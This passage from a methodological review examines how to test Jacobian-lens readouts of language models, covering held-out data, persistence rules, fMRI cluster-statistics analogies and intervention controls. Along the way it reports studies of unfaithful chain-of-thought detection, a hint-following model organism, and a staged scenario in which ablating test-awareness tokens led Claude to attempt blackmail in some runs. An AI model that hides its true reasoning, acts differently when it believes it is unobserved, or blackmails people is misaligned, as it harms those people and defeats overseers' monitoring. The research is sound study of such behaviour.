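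One lens study from October 2026, *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, separated most of these steps. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect when a model's written reasoning misrepresents how the model reached its answer. They took questions that had both a faithful and an unfaithful piece of reasoning and calculated the average difference between their hidden states at each layer and in each fifth of the text. They then found the tokens whose J-lens vectors best matched that difference. These *anchors*, such as "text", "provided" and "assess", supplied the features for a simple classifier.

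They fitted the lens on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They found the anchors on separate discovery questions and froze them before training the classifier. In five-fold cross-validation, they kept all the reasoning texts for one question in the same fold, which matters because four of their five datasets have about four texts per question. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful texts, for which guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the datasets, it was 0.749 with Qwen3 and 0.737 with Llama 3.1, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best competing methods.

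Wang and colleagues seem to have made one choice using the held-out data. For their main results, they report the configuration with the highest balanced accuracy, apparently measured on the same held-out predictions that they publish. Their detector averages 0.723 on four of the datasets in the main results with Qwen3, but 0.695 in a sensitivity test that also used all the layers. Part of the difference may come from selecting the highest-scoring configuration.

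The competing probes, by contrast, each used a single fixed layer, and the researchers adjusted only their own classifier for unequal group sizes. In the BonaFide dataset, 87.5% of the texts are unfaithful, so an unadjusted classifier tends to label too many texts unfaithful, which lowers its balanced accuracy. With Qwen3, the new detector beat one of these probes in balanced accuracy, 0.852 to 0.758, but the probe had a slightly higher AUC, 0.898 to 0.883. AUC does not depend on a cutoff. A fair comparison allows the same tuning for every method, using only the training data.

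The transfer tests are stronger evidence because the target dataset had no influence on the anchors. When the researchers found the anchors on one dataset and retrained only the classifier on another, the detector kept 97–99% of its balanced accuracy. When they also froze the classifier, it kept 88–90%. Because guessing already gives 0.5, a fall from 0.723 to 89% of that value, or 0.643, leaves only about two-thirds of the detector's advantage over guessing. A detector that had learned only the peculiarities of one dataset would have lost nearly all of that advantage.

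### Decoys and a holdout

In *Measurement Under Selection* (June 2026), Repantis, Gawde and Singh tested a related safeguard and measured how often it fails. Their procedure, Janus, searches for the kinds of question that a language model tends to get wrong. It does not use a lens, so the comparison with readouts is an analogy, but searching readouts for words that accompany bad behaviour would have the same form.

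The auditor first fixes a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question requires a long chain of lookups. On the discovery half of the data, Janus compares the error rates with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes-or-no labels many times to create *decoys*, fake properties with no link to the errors. Suppose there are $L$ real properties and $K$ decoys, and that $R$ real properties and $D$ decoys show a difference above some threshold. The estimated share of false findings is

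$$\frac{(L/K)\,D}{R}.$$

If 6 of 10 properties and 10 of 200 decoys pass, the estimate is 0.5/6, or about 8%. Janus uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. A property that passes must then show a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction in the holdout half.

Using 160 questions about linked tables, Janus selected six properties in a discovery half and confirmed them in a holdout. The three largest differences shrank from 67, 55 and 44 percentage points in the discovery half to 48, 42 and 34 in the holdout, while the three smaller ones all grew. This pattern would be expected if luck had helped put the largest differences at the top.

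Repantis and colleagues also shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that any finding had to be false. With the settings for one public benchmark, which had 115 questions and 41 properties, the discovery step produced at least one false finding in 23.0% of the runs. The holdout reduced this to 8.5%. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead, the rate was 4.6% before the same holdout and 1.4% after it. The holdout helped with both methods, but it did not make up for a weaker first step.

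The tradeoff was a high rate of misses. When the researchers planted a property that raised the error rate by 15 percentage points, Janus confirmed it in less than 10% of simulations. For an 80% chance of confirmation, the difference had to be about 36 points with 80 questions in each half, and more than 45 points with the settings for the 115-question benchmark. A lens study with 160 prompts and a similar split would probably also miss most moderate effects, so a failed confirmation would be only weak evidence against an effect.

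### A detector that missed its own margin

The commenter who used a Jacobian lens as a detector had preregistered the test. The commenter applied a ready-made lens for Qwen2.5-7B to a model organism that silently follows hints in its prompts, so the correct label for each case was known.

On held-out data, the lens scored 0.746 and the word-count classifier scored 0.690, a difference smaller than the preregistered margin. The comment therefore concludes that the lens has not proved more useful than reading the transcript. Without that margin, the same scores could easily have supported a claim that the lens detects information that the text does not show.

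The comment describes the control prompts' score of 0.591 as chance without explaining why, although the interval around that score excludes 0.5. Perhaps the commenter used "chance" to mean "no better than a control", since another control, which removed random stretches of text, also scored about 0.59.

Even on that reading, the control supports only the conclusion that the signal was considerably stronger when a hint was present. This is weaker than the comment's claim that the lens produced no false positives.

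The baseline also affects another of the comment's findings. When the commenter removed the model's written reasoning, the lens still scored 0.620, which the commenter counts as a surviving signal. That score is well above 0.5 but only 0.03 above the controls, or about one standard error. A preregistration for a lens detector should therefore state the score that counts as chance, as well as the margin for success.

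## Persistence across layers, prompts, lenses and models

Held-out prompts show whether a finding recurs in new data of the same kind. A *persistence criterion* counts a word as present only if it also recurs when something else changes, such as the layer, the wording of the prompt or the lens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues informally advised an automated auditor that an idea is more credible if it shows up across several layers or nearby positions. However, the auditor's tool returned only one layer, so the auditor could compare positions but not layers.

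### What each kind of persistence rules out

An exact criterion sets in advance how many top-ranked words count and how much recurrence is enough. In the table, a *hit* means the word is among a cell's top $k$.

| What changes | The word persists if it is a hit | Rules out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | at $r$ consecutive layers, at one position | Noise in one layer's readout | A chance hit that later layers inherit |
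| Position | at $m$ of $n$ neighbouring positions, in one layer | A reaction to a single token | An effect of the passage's topic |
| Wording | in a set share of rewordings with the same meaning | An accident of phrasing | Topic or association |
| Fitting text | under several lenses fitted the same way on separate texts | Sampling error in the lens | A bias that every fit shares |
| Type of lens | under a lens built on another principle | An error peculiar to one method | A bias that both lenses share, such as one from the unembedding |
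| Model | at a similar depth in separately trained models | A quirk of one model | Associations common in training text |

Passing a persistence criterion is weaker evidence when the word would often recur anyway. Suppose a researcher requires hits in at least 8 of 10 rewordings. If the word appears by luck in 5% of prompts, independently each time, the chance of passing is about one in 600 million. But if the topic alone brings the word up in 60% of prompts, the chance is 17%. The researcher therefore needs the rate for matched prompts on the same topic to interpret the result.

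### Why a run of layers is weak evidence

A run of hits is weaker evidence when neighbouring layers are similar (see the section on null models), and even partial carry-over between layers makes chance runs much more likely. Suppose a word has a 1% chance of being a hit at any given layer by luck. If the layers were independent, the probability of hits at four particular layers in a row would be 0.01⁴, or 10⁻⁸. If each hit is followed by another 90% of the time, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9³, or about 0.007, which is more than 700,000 times as high.

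If layers were independent, a search over all 25 layers of a typical display would find the word as a hit in at least one layer 22% of the time, and the four-layer rule would reduce this to about one search in 4.6 million. With 90% carry-over, the word is a hit in at least one layer in 3.4% of searches, and the rule reduces this only to 2.2%. Chance runs then last ten layers on average if the model is deep enough, so most pass the rule. Each extra layer the rule requires removes only about a tenth of the remaining false positives.

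The 90% figure is invented, but a researcher can measure the real rate on ordinary text by counting how often a word in the top ten at one layer is still there at the next. The rate may be especially high for the Jacobian lens. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, the lens favours directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer, stay roughly constant across positions and behave consistently across contexts. Some of the persistence in its readouts may therefore come from how the lens selects directions.

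### The same rule in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers have long relied on a similar rule. The reasoning, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, is that two neighbouring voxels are less likely to both pass a threshold by chance than one voxel is. The researcher chooses a *cluster-defining threshold*, such as p = 0.01 for a single voxel, and joins neighbouring voxels that pass it into clusters. A cluster counts as a finding only if it is larger than chance would normally produce. Standard software calculated this size cutoff from assumptions about the smoothness of the noise.

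Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson tested these calculations in *Cluster failure* (2016). They analysed scans of people at rest as if the people had been performing a task, so any task effect they found had to be false. They ran 3 million group analyses with three common software packages. At a permitted familywise error rate of 5%, the packages' formulas were too conservative for single voxels but invalid for clusters, with false-positive rates of up to 70%.

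*Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) explains the cause. The formulas assumed that the correlation between voxels fades with distance along a Gaussian curve, and that the noise is equally smooth throughout the brain. In real scans the correlation reaches much further and smoothness varies from place to place, so chance clusters can be larger than the formulas predict. The problem was worse with a more lenient cluster-defining threshold. In most of the original tests, the formulas did well at p = 0.001 but badly at p = 0.01.

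A fixed run length for lens readouts has the same weakness, because the similarity between layers also varies. Gurnee and colleagues compared the arrangement of J-lens vectors at each pair of layers and found three blocks of similar layers: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle block and a short final one. Chance hits probably last longer inside a block than across a boundary, so a run of four layers may be rarer by chance in some parts of the model than in others.

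### The replies to the cluster study

One objection was that a resting brain is not idle, so the scans contained real activity. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017) reply in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data* that the same resting networks appear in task scans, in the part of the signal that the task does not explain, so a method for task scans must be able to cope with them. This seems right, and it applies to lenses too. A null made of random numbers would be easier to handle than one made of real text, whose topics and repetitions are part of the noise.

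Other critics objected that the pretended tasks were unrealistic and had the same timing for everyone. Eklund and colleagues repeated the analyses with two pretended tasks and longer rests, and in one version gave each person a different schedule, but the error rates did not fall.

*Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* argues that the formulas fail only with a low cluster-defining threshold, and that this failure was already known and is predicted by the theory. The difference between results at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 mostly supports this. But in the repeated analyses, all the formula-based methods still performed poorly on one of the three sets of scans at 0.001, while a permutation test did fairly well on it.

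Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cluster failure*, add that the results depend heavily on the resolution to which researchers resample the scans. The equivalent setting in a lens display is the number of layers shown. Four neighbouring layers cover an eighth of the model's depth in a display of 25 layers, but only 3% in a 100-layer model. A persistence rule should therefore state the share of depth it requires as well as the number of layers.

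A sentence in the original paper also seemed to question some 40,000 studies. According to Discover's *Cluster Failure*, one of the paper's authors later clarified that this was the total number of fMRI studies. The 2018 paper estimates that at least 10% of 23,000 published studies used the threshold of 0.01, an unreliable setting that does not necessarily make a study's results false.

### A cluster test for readouts

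A permutation test can measure how long chance runs are instead of assuming it. *Cluster-mass permutation* gives each run a *mass*, the sum of its test statistics, so that both the length of a run and the strength of its effects count. A lens version for one word at one position would work as follows:

1. Record the word's score at every layer for matched prompts with and without the concept.
2. At each layer, calculate a t-statistic for the difference between the two groups.
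3. Join neighbouring layers whose t-statistic exceeds a cutoff fixed in advance, such as 2, and add up the t-statistics in each run.
4. Swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs, moving all the layers of a prompt together, and write down the largest mass anywhere in the model. Do this 999 times.
5. For each real run, add one to the number of shuffled maxima that equal or exceed its mass, and divide by 1,000.

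Step 4 preserves the correlation between layers because each shuffled result uses complete columns from real prompts. If chance hits usually last ten layers, they also do so in the shuffled data, and a real run has to exceed them in mass. Comparing runs with the largest mass controls the familywise error rate, as the maximum statistic does for single cells.

A significant run of layers shows that there is an effect somewhere in the run, but not that every layer has the effect or that the effect begins and ends where the run does. A claim that a word "enters at layer 12" therefore needs a separate test.

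The cutoff in step 3 is also somewhat arbitrary. *Threshold-free cluster enhancement* avoids it by considering every possible cutoff. If $t_\ell$ is the statistic at layer $\ell$, and $e_\ell(h)$ is the number of consecutive layers around $\ell$ whose statistics are at least $h$, the layer's score is

$$\int_0^{t_\ell} e_\ell(h)^{0.5}\, h^2\, dh.$$

The exponents 0.5 and 2 are the usual ones in brain imaging. With them, a layer with a t-statistic of 4 scores 21 if it is isolated and 43 if it belongs to a run of four layers that all have that t-statistic. An isolated layer with a t-statistic of 5 scores 42, almost the same as a layer in the run, whereas its cluster mass would be only 5, compared with 16 for the run. Threshold-free enhancement therefore gives relatively more weight than cluster mass to strong effects that span few layers. The researcher again compares each score with the largest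 score in each shuffle.

Eklund and colleagues found that permutation tests kept the error rate at 5% when comparing two groups, but not always when testing whether one group's brain activity differed from zero. They traced the failures to artifacts, probably from breathing and heartbeat, that were similar in many people. Cleaning the scans and using a two-sided test brought the rate down to 5%, though they had to retrain the cleaning software for one set of scans. A lens study that tests one set of prompts against zero has the same problem, because any feature the prompts share counts as an effect. Comparing two matched sets of prompts cancels the features that both sets share.

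Cluster mass and threshold-free enhancement are both proposals by analogy. None of the lens studies discussed so far has used them.

### Arithmetic in narrow bands

A rule that requires long runs of layers can miss real content that lasts only briefly. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires the steps 21, 42 and 49. All three numbers rise together in the readouts after the first third of the model. 21 reaches first place around 71% of the way through the model, 42 does so after about another 8% of the depth, and 49 does so only in the final layers.

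The researchers display 25 layers, about four percentage points apart, so 42 follows 21 by about two displayed layers. If 42 then replaces 21 at rank one, 21 was first in only about two displayed layers, and a rule that required four would reject 21. Accepting lower ranks would make the runs longer but also admit wrong numbers. In a related analysis of the same prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.5, "twent", 26 and 29 appeared alongside 21.

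The evidence for these narrow bands comes from the order of the numbers, which matches the order the calculation requires, and from an experiment without the lens that found the same depths, rather than from persistence. The researchers averaged hidden states over many prompts whose first step gave 21, did the same for another value, and added the difference to the model at one layer at a time. This changed the answer accordingly only at around 71% of the model's depth. The same procedure worked for 42 at around 79%, and for 49 only in the last few layers. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls this strong corroboration, but notes that the bands may be less sharp than they look because the display skips layers.

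Real content can also be confined to a few positions. In another experiment, Claude had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence. At tokens where one of these tasks appeared in the top ten, the other appeared only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a shuffled control. With two concepts and no arithmetic, the figure was 46%, compared with 53% in the control. A calculation therefore seems to displace other content at particular tokens, and a rule requiring a word at several neighbouring positions could miss its result.

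In Qwen 3.6 27B, the reviewer and two colleagues found Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" in the readouts for ambiguous sentences, much more often at punctuation marks and line breaks than at ordinary words. The reviewer suspects that models use punctuation marks and line breaks to summarise what came before. If so, a summary may appear at only one position.

### When a persistence rule costs more than it saves

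Suppose a search has produced a list of candidate words, and a share $\pi$ of them reflect real effects. A persistence rule keeps a real candidate with probability $s$ and a chance candidate with probability $f$. It therefore removes $(1-\pi)(1-f)$ of the list as false positives and loses $\pi(1-s)$ as true findings. If losing a true finding is $c$ times as bad as keeping a false one, the rule is worthwhile when

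$$(1-\pi)(1-f) > c\,\pi\,(1-s).$$

Suppose a rule requires a hit to appear in $r$ consecutive layers. Let $p$ be the probability that a real hit continues to the next layer, and $q$ the same probability for a chance hit. If we ignore runs cut short by the end of the model, $s = p^{\,r-1}$ and $f = q^{\,r-1}$. The table shows the results of a four-layer rule for 100 candidates, 30 of them real, with $q = 0.9$.

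| Real hits continue | Real candidates kept | Chance candidates kept | Real share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of the time | 27 of 30 | 51 of 70 | 35% |
| 90% of the time | 22 of 30 | 51 of 70 | 30% |
| 50% of the time | 4 of 30 | 51 of 70 | 7% |

In the last row, which resembles the arithmetic example, the rule removes 19 false positives and loses 26 true findings. With $c = 1$, it would be worthwhile only if less than 24% of the candidates were real. A word that passes is also much less likely to be real than one picked at random from the original list. In the middle row, the rule removes more false positives than true findings, but discarding 27% of the list at random would too.

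Persistence is therefore evidence for a word only if real effects last longer than chance ones ($p > q$). Researchers can estimate $q$ from matched prompts that lack the concept and $p$ from prompts with a known intermediate step. Both estimates should come from the kind of content under study, since a topic that the model represents throughout a paragraph probably lasts much longer than one step of a sum.

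Some studies do not require an effect to persist across layers. Davide and Collovà gave Minerva-7B prompts that contained a falsehood, and counted the model as still representing the truth if the true word reached the top ranks anywhere in a band of layers. This rule keeps brief effects, but searching several layers makes chance hits more likely, so it needs a baseline from the same search. They averaged over the band instead when comparing risky and safe prompts. Averaging does not require an effect to appear in consecutive layers, but it dilutes one that occupies only two.

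### Refitting the lens

A Jacobian lens depends on the texts it averages over. Gurnee and colleagues fitted lenses on between 1 and 1,000 prompts and found that scores improved only modestly beyond ten. The review describes ten prompts as almost as good as 1,000 and a single prompt as "pretty respectable". Changes to the fitting method, such as holding the model's attention fixed or replacing the average with a median, also made little difference to the scores.

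These scores measure how often a lens finds known intermediate concepts across many prompts. Two lenses can have the same score and still give different results for a particular word. Suppose many lenses are each fitted on a different set of ten prompts, and a word's score averages 0.3 above the cutoff for the top ten, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores are normally distributed, the word makes the top ten in 73% of these lenses. With 1,000 prompts per lens, the standard deviation should fall to about 0.05, and the word would nearly always make the top ten. The standard deviation can fall more slowly than this, because a few prompts sometimes have far larger Jacobians than the rest.

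*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a finding held when the lens was refitted on different text. The researchers compared two versions of each of three Qwen1.5 models. One version had received only safety training, while the other had first been trained on 1,000 harmful examples and then given the same safety training. Both versions refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers counted how many of the lens's top 20 words named a harmful goal or a means to it, as judged by a language model that did not know which version had produced each word. They fitted lenses on three separate sets of text, and with each lens, the 4B model's previously exposed version had the higher count in all eight categories of harm.

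They also changed the lens. The table shows the average difference in the number of such words per list, based on one training run per model.

| Lens | 0.5B model | 4B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian, fitted to each version | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| Jacobian, fitted once to the original model | 0.136 | 0.302 | 0.242 |
| Logit | −0.006 | 0.052 | 0.035 |

The direction of the difference is the same in all but one case, but its size varies. For the 4B model, it ranges from about one extra word in every 19 lists to one in every three. Yang and colleagues conclude that the Jacobian lens detects the difference more strongly. That is plausible, but a larger difference is not necessarily more accurate.

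The result could also persist across lenses because the two versions wrote different text. The researchers took the readouts while each version was writing its own answer. If the exposed version names the danger more often when it refuses, any lens could return more words about the danger, whatever the model retains from its earlier training. Applying the lenses to both versions on identical text would separate these explanations.

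### Agreement between lenses

Agreement between two lenses is informative only at some layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Claude, the three main lenses almost never rank the same word first. Between about 38% and 58% of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens often finds concepts that the logit lens misses. From 62% to 92%, the two increasingly agree, and in the last few layers all three lenses return the token the model is about to write.

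Requiring the logit lens to confirm every finding would discard many of the Jacobian lens's findings from earlier layers, while almost any finding from the last layers would pass. Agreement between the two lenses is most informative between 62% and 92% of the model's depth, where they can agree but don't do so automatically.

*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides a Jacobian lens and an R-lens for each of eight models, which makes it easy to compare results from the two. The lenses in each pair use the same 25 prompts, so if they agree, the result probably does not depend on how derivatives pass back through the model, though it could still depend on the prompts.

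### How stable are other interpretability results?

Researchers have studied stability more thoroughly for *circuits*, the small parts of a network that seem to produce a particular behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly searched for circuits in three small models while changing the data or the settings. They measured how much the circuits overlapped using the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

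Redrawing the prompts at random from the same dataset, a procedure called the *bootstrap*, gave an average index of 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections. The average was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, though the paraphrases covered only two of the three tasks. Changing the settings could lower the overlap much more. In one model, two settings gave circuits whose overlap with the typical circuit was only 0.071 and 0.086.

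Part of the instability comes from the models themselves. Even when the researchers calculated each connection's effect exactly, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Fast approximations added more variation, and choosing a limited set of connections turned small differences in scores into different circuits.

A small difference in scores can also decide whether a word makes a top-ten list, so lens readouts may be unstable for a similar reason. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. This threshold would be strict for readouts, because two top-ten lists that share nine words have an index of 0.82 and two that share eight have only 0.67. Lists can also differ because one contains "fake" and the other "fraud", so grouping related words before comparing lists would be fairer.

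### From Claude to other models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides evidence from 19 language models in five families that J-lens vectors work in many models. In 18 of them, adding a word's vector to the hidden states about halfway through the model made that word the top prediction for 92–100% of the 300 words tested. In the remaining model, Qwen3-8B, this happened for only 52% of the words at that depth, but for 98.7% when the vector was added 73% of the way through. A rule that required the same effect at the same depth would have wrongly excluded Qwen3-8B. The experiment does not show that different models give similar readouts for the same prompt.

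The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B tested more of the original findings. Neel Nanda, who wrote *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, carried it out with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They fitted their lens on 25 passages and wrote new test questions that suited the model's abilities.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Intended word behind a misspelling | Replicated |
| English concepts behind foreign-language prompts | Replicated |
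| Thinking about one thing while copying another | Moderate success |
| Changing the item that the model says it chose | Weak but positive effect |
| Blocks of similar layers | Present, but less distinct |
| Unnamed concept behind a passage | Low scores, counted as a success after inspection |
| Two-step factual questions | Weak effect; swapping the answer worked better |
| Planned rhymes | Failed |
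| Arithmetic | Failed |

The model, the fitting texts and the questions all changed at once, so the successes make it unlikely that the basic method works only on Claude or only on Anthropic's prompts. The low scores for unnamed concepts are weaker evidence.

The failures are harder to interpret because any of those changes could have caused them. The arithmetic failure matters most for persistence rules, because it means the clearest example of real but brief content still comes only from Claude. A follow-up could narrow down the cause by choosing sums that Qwen answers correctly without writing out any steps, then checking whether the intermediate results appear with a lens fitted on 1,000 prompts.

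## Interventions as a check on readouts

A word can persist across layers, rewordings and lenses without affecting anything the model does. Testing the use claim described earlier, that later computation depends on the word, requires an *intervention*. The researcher changes the hidden state partway through a run, lets the remaining layers continue, and compares the output with that of an unaltered run. J-lens vectors make this easy, because the vector that scores a word in a readout can also be used to add the word to the hidden state or remove it. Interventions also produce false positives, so they need controls as much as readouts do.

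### Adding, removing and swapping words

*Steering* adds a multiple of a token's vector to the hidden state, giving $h + \alpha v_t$. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the word and a negative one weakens it. *Ablation* projects the vector out by subtracting just enough of it to make the word's score zero.

A *coordinate swap* exchanges two words. It treats part of the hidden state as a mixture of the vectors $v_s$ and $v_t$, exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything else alone:

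$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

Here $V$ has $v_s$ and $v_t$ as its columns, the pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ finds the best-fitting amounts $c$, and $\sigma$ exchanges them.

For example, let the vector for "spider" be (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the hidden state (2.6, 0.8, 5). The state then contains 2 units of "spider", 1 unit of "ant" and something unrelated in the third coordinate. The swap changes the amounts from (2, 1) to (1, 2).

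| Operation | New hidden state | Score of "spider" | Score of "ant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.6, 0.8, 5) | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Add 2 × "ant" | (3.8, 2.4, 5) | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Project out "spider" | (0, 0.8, 5) | 0 | 0.64 |
| Swap | (2.2, 1.6, 5) | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The two vectors overlap, so adding the "ant" vector also raises the "spider" score, and removing the "spider" vector also removes most of the "ant" score. The swap exchanges the two scores exactly because the vectors have the same length.

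### Which part of a concept controls the report

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories and then name it in one word. In one trial, the model was about to say "Soccer", but it said "Rugby" after they swapped the vectors for the two words at every token position. They chose the new items at random, excluding the ten answers the model was already most likely to give.

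This success is unsurprising, since a J-lens vector is defined as a direction that makes a word more likely. Testing whether other representations of the same concept work as well is more informative, so the researchers used concept vectors, the directions described earlier that come from asking the model to talk about each concept. They split each one into a J-space component of up to 16 J-lens vectors and a much larger remainder, then repeated the swaps with each part, scaled to the same magnitude.

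| What they swapped | Trials with the new item in the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

Even the 5% might depend on the J-space, if later layers detect the concept in the remainder and write its J-lens vectors themselves. To check this, the researchers *clamped* the relevant J-lens coordinates, holding them at their values from the unaltered run at every position and layer, which reduced the remainder's effect to zero.

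A second experiment gave a similar result. The researchers told the model that a thought might have been implanted in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the vector for "lightning" to the user's message, the model mentioned lightning only where its reply named the thought. The J-space component produced reports nearly as often as the pure vectors, while the remainder produced few, even at several times the strength.

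These experiments support the use claim that the item the model names depends much more on the J-space component than on the remainder. Scaling the two parts to equal magnitude favours the J-space component, because the remainder is nearly four times as long in the original concept vectors. The second experiment largely addresses this concern, since pushing much harder along the remainder did not make it more effective.

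The clamping result is weaker than it looks. In the last few layers, a word's J-lens vector nearly coincides with the unembedding row that scores the word. If the clamp included those layers, it held the word's score almost fixed, so the effect would have vanished whatever route it took.

The experiments also don't show that other tasks use the same representation. As described earlier, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named but not the language it wrote in. The experiments show that the model's answer depended on this direction, but not that the model was thinking about soccer in any richer sense.

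### The word, the step or the answer

Changing a word's direction may only change whether the model says that word. The simplest control is to swap the directions of two words and measure an outcome that contains neither word. Gurnee and colleagues asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and swapping "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap made the matching new answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

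In another test, the model had to give the first letter of the number of characters in a line. For a line of 46 characters, it answered "F". When the researchers replaced the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, it answered "S", although it never wrote a number.

In two-step questions, swapping the intermediate could also insert the new answer directly, because the vector for "spider" may overlap with the one for "8", and "ant" with "6". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers and compared the layers at which each swap worked. If the intermediate swap worked only through overlap, both should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer.

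The control can also give the opposite result, as in the Qwen replication, where swapping the answer always worked better. Without the control, that test would have looked like a modest success.

Clamping is more convincing for two-step questions than for verbal reports, because the clamped word (the intermediate, such as "spider") differs from the measured word (the answer, such as "8"). For 90 questions, the researchers built a vector for each intermediate from prompts that implied it through different clues. Swapping the J-space component of these vectors produced the new answer in 61% of trials, about the same as the 60% for pure J-lens vectors. Swapping the remainder produced it in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the researchers clamped the intermediate's J-lens coordinates. Clamping the intermediate does not directly fix the answer, so most of the remainder's effect probably passes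 through the J-space.

When a model reasons at length, it is harder to tell whether an ablation changed what the model silently recognized or only what it wrote. In the staged blackmail scenario, the researchers ablated the vectors of 28 tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* suggests that the ablation may simply stop the model from writing these words, and that a model that has not written "this is a test" may behave differently.

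The published figures allow a rough check. Among runs that never mentioned a test, none of the about 52 unaltered runs led to blackmail, but up to 13 of the about 175 ablated runs did. If there were 13 cases and the ablation made no difference among such runs, the chance that all 13 would be ablated runs is about 3%. This suggests that the ablation has an effect beyond the wording, which the reviewer also expects. But the runs came from only six prompts, so they are not independent.

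A more direct control would leave the hidden states alone and forbid the 28 tokens in the output. If blackmail rose just as much, the written words would be enough to explain the result.

### When a push breaks the model

A strong enough push in almost any direction will change a model's output. In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) measured how strong the push has to be. They found the word that most often ranked first in the Jacobian lens readouts of a model's last ten layers, then steered along that word's vector in both directions. They increased the push in steps of 1% of the hidden state's length until the answer changed. On trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers changed at an average push of 15% and its wrong answers at 5%. Wrong answers changed at a smaller push than correct ones in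 all 15 combinations of model and dataset.

Komanduri and colleagues propose measuring a model's uncertainty by the size of the push needed to change its answer. Their result means that when an intervention used to check a readout changes an answer, the change partly reflects how fragile that answer already was. If swaps succeed more often on one set of questions than another, the model may have been less sure of its answers to the first set. The study compares right answers with wrong ones but does not compare J-lens directions with random ones, so it does not show how much of the effect depends on the chosen word.

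One way to check whether an ablation has caused general damage is to test abilities it should not affect. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, but spared those for the model's ten most likely output words so that it could still produce them. With the heaviest version of the ablation, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, but scores on multiple-choice exam questions and sentiment classification barely changed, so the ablation had not broken the model as a whole.

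Another control applies the same change to a model in which the concept should matter less. The same team trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted, which made it more honest even without interruptions. The training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a test of whether it admitted to fabricating a software bug. Ablating 176 tokens related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. On a second test, the same kind of ablation raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 and the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48. More than half of the trained model's increase on that test could therefore be a general effect of the ablation.

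*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* includes a small steering experiment on the Chinese tokens for "what does it mean" that appear in Qwen's readouts. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia call these *interpretative meta-tokens* because the tokens seem to describe a kind of processing rather than its subject. To test whether the model uses them to interpret a sentence, the researchers steered against four of them. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unaltered model explained the pun, while the steered model praised eggs as a healthy breakfast.

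The researchers used six prompts, two each for puns, rhymes and hints at wordplay, and generated 50 replies per prompt. They chose the prompts because the meta-tokens were prominent in the readouts, not because steering worked on them. This avoids the circularity of choosing prompts by their causal effect and then measuring that effect. However, six prompts is a small sample, and the result applies only to prompts where the tokens are prominent. The researchers did handpick the replies they printed.

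For each prompt and vector, the researchers used the strongest steering that left the model coherent, so every test ran close to the point where the model broke down. As a control, they steered with random vectors, each also raised to its own limit. These had little or no effect on whether the model recognised the pun, rhyme or wordplay, while the meta-tokens consistently reduced recognition. General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the reviewer cautions that it is always difficult to rule out. The researchers counted only coherent, on-topic replies, and steering may change which replies pass that filter. It would help to report how many replies the filter removed for each vector.

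Ablating the meta-tokens had almost no effect, unlike steering against them. This is probably because a J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses. Suppose the two have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and the concept has a strength of 1. Projecting out the J-lens vector leaves 64% of the concept. Steering against it hard enough to cancel the concept completely leaves an unrelated component with a strength of 1.33. Weak interventions can therefore miss real effects, while stronger ones add changes the researcher did not intend. This is why, according to the review, errors in the lens should matter more for interventions than for readouts.

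### When a judge mistakes nonsense for a finding

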